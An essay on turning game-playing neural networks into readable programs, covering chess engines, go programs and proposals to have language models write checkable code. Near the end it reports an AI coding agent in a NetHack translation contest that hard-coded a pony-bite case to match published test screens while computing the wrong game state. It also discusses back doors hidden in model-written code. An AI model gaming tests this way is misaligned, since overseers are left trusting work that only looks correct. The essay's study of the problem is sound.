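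Another key-and-door game has only 16,944 positions, so every term could be calculated. One set of programs, with six rules each, disagreed with the teacher's top choice 5 per cent of the time. If every disagreement is assumed to be as harmful as possible, a general bound allows a difference of about 990 points between the programs and the teacher, in a game where perfect play earns about 0.81. The programs actually earned 0.073 points more than the teacher.

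Garrido-Merchán then took networks whose training he had stopped early and let the system edit the rules extracted from them, keeping a change only if it raised the exact score. The edited program played perfectly in 14 of 15 runs, but its disagreement with the teacher rose from 29 to 32 per cent. He describes the result as "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone".

Even a search that optimises only fidelity can produce a program that plays better than its teacher outside the positions it learned from. Duan and colleagues tested their copy of POMO on problems with 500 cities, five times as many as in training, and its routes were nearly 15 per cent shorter than POMO's. That helps anyone who wants short routes, but the copy would have badly misled anyone using it to predict how POMO handles large maps. Similarly, a search that selected programs by their score against ring attacks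 would favour copies of KataGo that lack its weakness to them.

### What a reader still can't read

The main gap in the routing programs' readability is the router. A reader can follow each program and see what weight it received, but not why the router chose that weight. In the example with cities A and B, the weights alone determined where the route went. The quality of the routes also depends on the programs. Routes were much worse when Duan and colleagues trained the router on a fixed bank of expert-written programs. They suggest replacing the router with a program, but warn that the replacement would have to be flexible enough.

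The programs can be much shorter. When Duan and colleagues limited each program to two basic measurements and removed the programs they could spare, one bank shrank from 537 statements to 51, though the router remained a neural network. With a search over many possible routes, the extra route length rose only from 0.03 to 0.58 per cent.

An extracted program can also have the wrong constants. In one of Tey and Jiang's tests, which converts marks to letter grades, the model found the right structure but put boundaries in the wrong places, for example at 90 instead of 93. Its programs matched only 52 per cent of cases. Neither a reader nor the model can infer the correct boundaries from the structure. The house-buying rule has similar constants, and 100 answers aren't enough to determine whether Gemini's decision changes at $150,000 or somewhere nearby.

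Perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee readable reasons either. The human fertiliser rule was to apply 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program gives the same amounts at the same times, but its tests subtract other quantities from the amount of nitrogen, including the number of days since planting. Each test is easy to carry out, but subtracting days from nitrogen has no obvious meaning. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relied on sensible factors, but the original rule is much easier to understand.

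### The largest game with high fidelity

Among these systems, the largest game with a reported fidelity above 95 per cent is DoorKey on an 8 by 8 grid, where small trees matched 98.7 per cent of the network's choices. The 100-city salesman problem is far larger, with about 10^155 possible routes, but its fidelity was 94 per cent, and it isn't a game with an opponent. The Atari programs play more complicated games than DoorKey, but Kohler and colleagues report only the programs' scores.

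The nearest attempt at a game like go learned from human chess players. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, gave a learning program 1,297 positions from online games between beginners, with the moves the beginners chose. The program looked for Prolog rules built from chess concepts, such as moving a piece to a square from which it attacks two others. On 100 new positions, the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did. A network might be easier to copy, because beginners are inconsistent and the researchers couldn't ask them about further positions, as DAgger would. But none of the work described here reports high fidelity to a network that plays chess or go.

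## Can a readable program play as well as a learned one?

A programmer who gives up on matching a network's moves can still try to match its playing strength, without studying the network at all. Richard Ngo's objection in Filan's thread applies even to this easier goal. Ngo thought that capturing a program's instincts in written statements would mean reviving GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), in which people write a program's knowledge as explicit rules. Learned systems have replaced such programs in most areas. He said he was being unusually critical because several AI safety plans had come to depend on very optimistic expectations about interpretability, and he wanted their supporters to defend those expectations.

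Chess is the best place to test the objection, because hand-coded AI did very well there and its replacement is on record.

### Chess knowledge written by hand

Until 2020, the leading chess program Stockfish judged positions with a hand-written evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes this as a function of chess concepts that experts chose and then tuned by playing large numbers of test games. The concepts include material, king safety and pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.

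Most concepts have one value for the middlegame, *M*, and another for the endgame, *E*. The program blends them according to how many pieces remain:

$$\text{score} = pM + (1-p)E$$

Here *p* falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. If an advanced pawn earns a bonus of 0.5 in the middlegame and 2 in the endgame, it earns 1.625 when *p* is 0.25. A chess player can see why the bonus rises, since fewer pieces are left to stop the pawn. The exact values are harder to justify, because the programmers kept whichever won more games.

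The search applies this evaluation to positions several moves ahead. In its simplest form, it is only a few lines long:

```
value(position, depth):
    if the game is over:  return the result
    if depth is 0:        return evaluation(position)
    for each legal move:
        v = -value(position after the move, depth - 1)
    return the highest v
```

All values are from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, so the minus sign turns the opponent's gain into a loss. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking four half-moves ahead means evaluating 810,000 positions. Alpha-beta pruning, which Stockfish uses, skips most of them. Once the search finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case, it evaluates only 1,799 positions.

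As with an endgame table, a person can read every part of this program but can't understand it as a whole, because the reason for a particular move may involve millions of positions.

### How the network replaced it

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could do the same job. Programmers had first used this design, called NNUE, in shogi. Its inputs are basic facts about where the pieces stand relative to the king, and most moves change only a few of them, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of starting again. The developers trained the network on millions of positions, using evaluations they got by searching a moderate number of moves ahead.

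They then played the two versions against each other. In 60,000 fast games, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games on eight processor threads, it led by about 89. The search was broadly the same, so the difference came almost entirely from how the two versions evaluated positions. The network version won even though it examined positions at about half the speed of the old one, as Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

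The network did more than make the same judgements more accurately. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a commentary on a championship for chess programs, reports that its writer ran matches between the two versions and was most surprised that the network version defended better. Defence was not usually a strength of programs that had taught themselves.

The gap grew as the developers improved the network. *Syzygy tablebases*, part of Stockfish's documentation, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 points behind. With that deficit, the hand-written evaluation would score about 19 per cent against the network, counting draws as half a win.

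The developers kept the old evaluation for three years, partly because they hoped its concepts would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, which reproduces their note on the change, says this never happened. By then, the program used the old code only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. The code made up about a quarter of Stockfish and added about two Elo points. The timestamp in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) dates its removal to 11 July 2023. Stockfish 16.1 included a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide, so a network had taken over the old code's last task.

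This history supports Ngo only in part. Stockfish's developers called the old evaluation "probably the best of its class". In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum discussion, one user reported testing Stockfish 16 in fast games with only the hand-written evaluation. In those tests it was 30 to 40 rating points stronger than the last version before the neural network was added, and still among the top 14 or 15 chess programs. A program with hand-coded chess knowledge and a good search therefore played far better than any human, although it was no longer the best available.

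The readable program could also close some of the gap if it were given more time. If each doubling of its time were worth 60 points, it would need about 18 times as long to gain 250 points. Each doubling tends to add less than the one before, so it could need much more. Anyone who claims that a readable program is as strong as a learned one therefore has to state how much time each gets.

Another participant in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* thought dropping the old code was a mistake. Its elements corresponded to concepts in traditional strategy books, so comparing the two versions showed how far human concepts could go and where something "inhuman" took over. This correspondence also let people adapt the program to a person's level. The developers chose between the versions by playing strength, so their tests would not have measured either use.

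The network's training also relied heavily on the code it replaced. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that Stockfish's network learned from values that an earlier Stockfish calculated using human chess heuristics. The readable program produced these values by searching ahead, and the unreadable network trained on them evaluated positions better without searching as far. Later networks also learned from other sources. For version 18, released in 2026, Stockfish could train on more than 100 billion positions that Leela Chess Zero had evaluated.

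### Chess without looking ahead

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried to train a network to reproduce the results of the search, too. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the values. To play, the largest one estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate. It never examines the opponent's replies. In fast games on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one that was not in its training data.

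The researchers also ran a tournament between programs and tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the program found every move of the solution.

| Player | Searches ahead? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy head only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
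| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The tournament didn't include a hand-written evaluation, because Stockfish 16 normally uses its network. Subtracting 250 points from Stockfish's 2711 gives a rough estimate of 2460 for a hand-written evaluation with search. That would put it slightly ahead of the best network without search and roughly level with AlphaZero at 400 simulations. The 250-point difference between the two evaluations depends on the time limit and the opponents, so the order could easily change.

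Programs with similar ratings may play very differently. The transformer and Leela's policy head have almost the same rating, but the transformer solved about 680 more puzzles, so the two must have played different moves in at least that many puzzles. The transformer solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 points lower. A rating also depends on the opponents. On Lichess, the transformer's rating was 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs.

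The calculations differ even more than the moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, the transformer performs roughly 640 billion multiplications in a fixed order to evaluate the positions one move ahead. A search with a hand-written evaluation does much simpler arithmetic on a huge number of positions. If both pick the same rook move, the search can also output the line of play that makes other moves worse, while the transformer outputs only a list of estimated winning chances.

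The transformer that replaced the search stayed more than 400 rating points behind the Stockfish it learned from, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy is still out of reach. They suggest that better designs may help more than larger networks. Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team soon supported this with Chessformer, a transformer that represents the relations between squares more flexibly. It matched earlier grandmaster-level transformers with about a thirtieth of the computation. It also recognised some fortresses (unbreakable defences set up by the weaker side), which traditional chess programs often misjudge.

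### Strength in a few kilobytes

A program that can search needs little stored knowledge. In the early 1980s, David Horne's 1K ZX Chess fitted a chess opponent into 672 bytes on a home computer, although it left out several rules, including castling. Hobbyists now write programs, such as 4ku, that fit into 4,096 bytes when compressed, follow all the rules and can beat nearly any human player.

The chess federation FIDE and Google set a looser limit for a contest that ran from late 2024 to early 2025. Each program had to fit into 64 kibibytes (about 524,000 bits) when compressed and use no more than five mebibytes of memory. At 32 bits each, the weights of the largest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained would take about 8.6 billion bits, more than 16,000 times the file limit. Several leading teams still fit a small neural network alongside their search, so even a tight limit didn't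 make everyone return to hand-written knowledge.

These programs show that strong play can be written down with little information. Most of the information about a particular position comes from the search, which calculates it when needed and then discards it. The transformer has to store enough in its weights to play well without that search. The programs are shorter but need more calculation at run time, just as the program that generates an endgame table is much shorter than the table but takes longer to run than a lookup.

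Programmers make these files smaller by shortening names and removing comments. They usually write a normal version first, which is the better one to learn from. Even from that version, a reader learns only how to search and a few rules for judging positions, much less than the program can compute about a position in a second.

### The gap in go

Go was much harder than chess for hand-coded AI. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess, so a search can't look as far ahead. Positions are also harder to evaluate. Adding up the pieces gives a useful first estimate in chess, but a go stone's value depends entirely on its position, and whether a group will survive may depend on stones across the board.

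GNU Go, one of the best-known older programs, used hand-written patterns and small searches to decide whether groups of stones could live. From 2006, stronger programs such as Crazy Stone and Zen used Monte Carlo tree search instead. They estimated a position's value by playing many quick, partly random games from it and counting the wins, so they needed no written evaluation, though they still used patterns to choose sensible moves. Crazy Stone learned its pattern values from human games, so even the best programs before deep networks were not entirely hand-written.

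DeepMind's researchers put these programs and their own on one rating scale in their papers on AlphaGo (2016) and AlphaGo Zero (2017).

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| GNU Go | 431 |
| Pachi | 1298 |
| Zen | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3055 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5185 |

AlphaGo Zero is rated more than 3,200 points above Crazy Stone. That lead implies odds of over 100 million to one, which no set of games could confirm, so handicap games show the gap better than the exact number does. Crazy Stone needed a four-stone handicap to beat the professional Yoshio Ishida in 2013. The 2016 version of AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone the same handicap and won 77 per cent of their games, and AlphaGo Zero was over 2,000 points stronger than that version. The later KataGo is also much stronger than the older programs.

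The raw network's rating makes the prospects for hand-written go knowledge look even worse. Without looking ahead, the network was rated more than 1,100 points above a program that played out thousands of games before each move. A hand-written evaluation with a good search is at least comparable to a network without search in chess, but it is far weaker in go.

The chess and go gaps aren't fully comparable, because about half of the games in Stockfish's tests were draws, which keeps chess ratings close together, while go games rarely end in a draw. But draws can't account for the whole difference between a gap of 250 points in chess and one of 3,200 in go. Ngo's objection is therefore much stronger for go, the game that Filan chose. Someone who wrote a strong readable go program would have to discover go knowledge that decades of work on older programs failed to capture. This may still be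 possible, since programmers largely stopped trying once networks worked.

### Having language models write the program

Hand-coded AI was weak in some areas and slow to build. A large team at IBM spent about four years on Watson, the system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Some AI safety researchers have proposed having language models write the code, since they could do the equivalent of centuries of programming on a single project.

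Under this proposal, an unreadable model writes a readable program, and people rely only on the program. They can check it without trusting the model, just as they can check a proof without trusting the mathematician. When a language model gives medical advice directly, testers can only try many questions and see whether it ever recommends homeopathy, but if it writes a set of medical rules instead, they might be able to prove that the rules never recommend it for any input. In go, they could try to prove that a program never fills the last space keeping its own group alive.

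Supporters of the proposal argue that it should be easier than interpretability. Suppose the task is to produce any program that plays about as well as KataGo, together with an explanation of how it works. Someone who could fully explain KataGo could complete the task by submitting KataGo with that explanation. But the task also allows other programs, which may be easier to explain. It can therefore be no harder than explaining KataGo, and it may be much easier.

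The argument is sound, but we couldn't learn from the new program how KataGo responds to an unfamiliar strategy. The argument also leaves open whether either task is possible. Critics of the proposal expect that a strong chess program has to reward some odd-looking features of a position only because they correlate with winning. A reader who kept asking why would eventually find no explanation except that rewarding them works on average. Supporters reply that people give each other such advice all the time, for example to start a maze from the end, and that a rule is acceptable if a reader can understand what it makes the program do. That standard would permit some of interstice's 20,000 coefficients, but a reader still couldn't see how thousands of them combine in one position.

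A compromise is to make only part of the program readable. A language model could write a thousand short functions that each detect something a player would recognise, such as three pawns in front of a king. A network would combine their outputs, and it might need fewer weights because it would not have to detect those patterns itself. Stockfish's history is a reason for doubt, since keeping the old evaluation for three years produced no useful inputs for the new one. But its developers wanted strength at high speed, and every extra input takes time to calculate. Someone who cared more about readability might accept the slower speed.

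Chess is a poor game for measuring how much language models extend what readable programs can do. The code of Stockfish and many other strong programs is public, so a model that writes a strong chess engine may mostly be repeating what people worked out before 2020. The engine's rating would show that the model can program, but hand-written chess programs were already superhuman. A readable go program that beat professionals would be much better evidence, because the model would have no such program to imitate. Testers would also have to check that the model hadn't trained a network and stored its weights in the code.

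Reviewers have to be able to check the code the model writes. The proposal fails if they miss a flaw or a deliberate back door, which becomes more likely as the program grows.

### Readable code that nobody reads

Programmers already face this problem. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, creator of the JavaScript tool Bun, and Andrew Kelley, creator of the programming language Zig, argued over a version of Bun rewritten in another language. They disagreed about whether tests could catch the bugs in about a million lines of code that nobody had reviewed. In *Hunting Zombies*, Bau (2026) studied a smaller case in which anyone can inspect the results.

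People have been extending the dungeon game NetHack for over four decades, and its latest version has 442,901 lines of code, mostly in C. David Bau, who normally studies the insides of neural networks, describes a contest in which AI coding agents translate it into JavaScript. The organisers recorded 88 games, published half of them and kept the rest secret. An entry receives the same keystrokes as the original and should produce the same screen after each one, for about 22,000 screens. The tests also track how often the program generates a random number, so that later dice rolls match.

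One entry, from an agent run by Florian Brand, was nearly perfect on the published games but did far worse on the secret ones. Bau found out why in a scene where the player's pony bites and destroys a zombie. The agent had written code specifically for the second bite of a saddled pony. When the bite succeeds, the code rolls the dice for damage only to keep the sequence of random numbers correct, then ignores the result and deletes the zombie.

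Owen Lockwood's entry draws the same screens by working out the fight. It subtracts the damage from the zombie's hit points, the measure of how much injury it can survive, and removes it when none are left. It then makes the pony stronger, as the original game does. The differences are invisible on the screen:

| After the bite | Original game | Lockwood's version | Brand's version |
|---|---|---|---|
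| Pony's hit points | 7 out of 8 | 7 out of 8 | 7 out of 7 |
| Zombie's hit points | 0 out of 2 | 0 out of 2 | 2 out of 2, but removed |

Each line of Brand's version is ordinary JavaScript, and a reviewer who saw the pony code would reject it at once. But the agent produced about 130,000 lines in five weeks. A person carefully reviewing 300 lines an hour would need about eleven working weeks to read them, and more than a year and a half to read a million. Bau compares this to the problem with neural networks, which also contain too much for anyone to read, though they consist of numbers rather than code.

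Lockwood avoided the trap by having his agent reproduce the original game's hidden state after every keystroke. He changed the original game to record facts such as each monster's position and hit points, and had the new version record the same facts. A comparison tool stopped at the first difference and pointed to the nearby part of the original code. A special case for one pony would have failed this comparison immediately, because the zombie still had two hit points.

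Lockwood's version scored lower than Brand's on the published games but lost much less of its score on the secret ones. In one secret game, Brand's version put a monster three squares away from the correct square, where Lockwood's version had it throughout. The monster stayed in the dark for sixty keystrokes, so the mistake didn't show on screen. With only two entries, the method may not fully explain the difference, and Lockwood's tool checks only the facts he chose to record. Still, the pony code shows how a program can pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

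The same thing could happen with a go program. If a coding agent were rewarded for its program's score against a fixed set of opponents, it could add special replies to the openings they play most often. The program's rating would rise and every line would be readable, but it might still lose badly to a new opponent. Testing it against secret opponents would help, as secret games did in the NetHack contest, and so would testing it against an opponent trained to find weaknesses.

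Lockwood's method would be harder to apply to KataGo. The original NetHack has named quantities such as hit points, so he knew what to compare. KataGo's network has no quantity labelled "this group is safe", and a programmer who only wants equal strength has no reason to reproduce the network's intermediate steps. The tests would have to be based on go itself. For example, a reviewer could have the program list the groups it classifies as safe, then play out the positions to test those classifications, as well as checking who wins the game.
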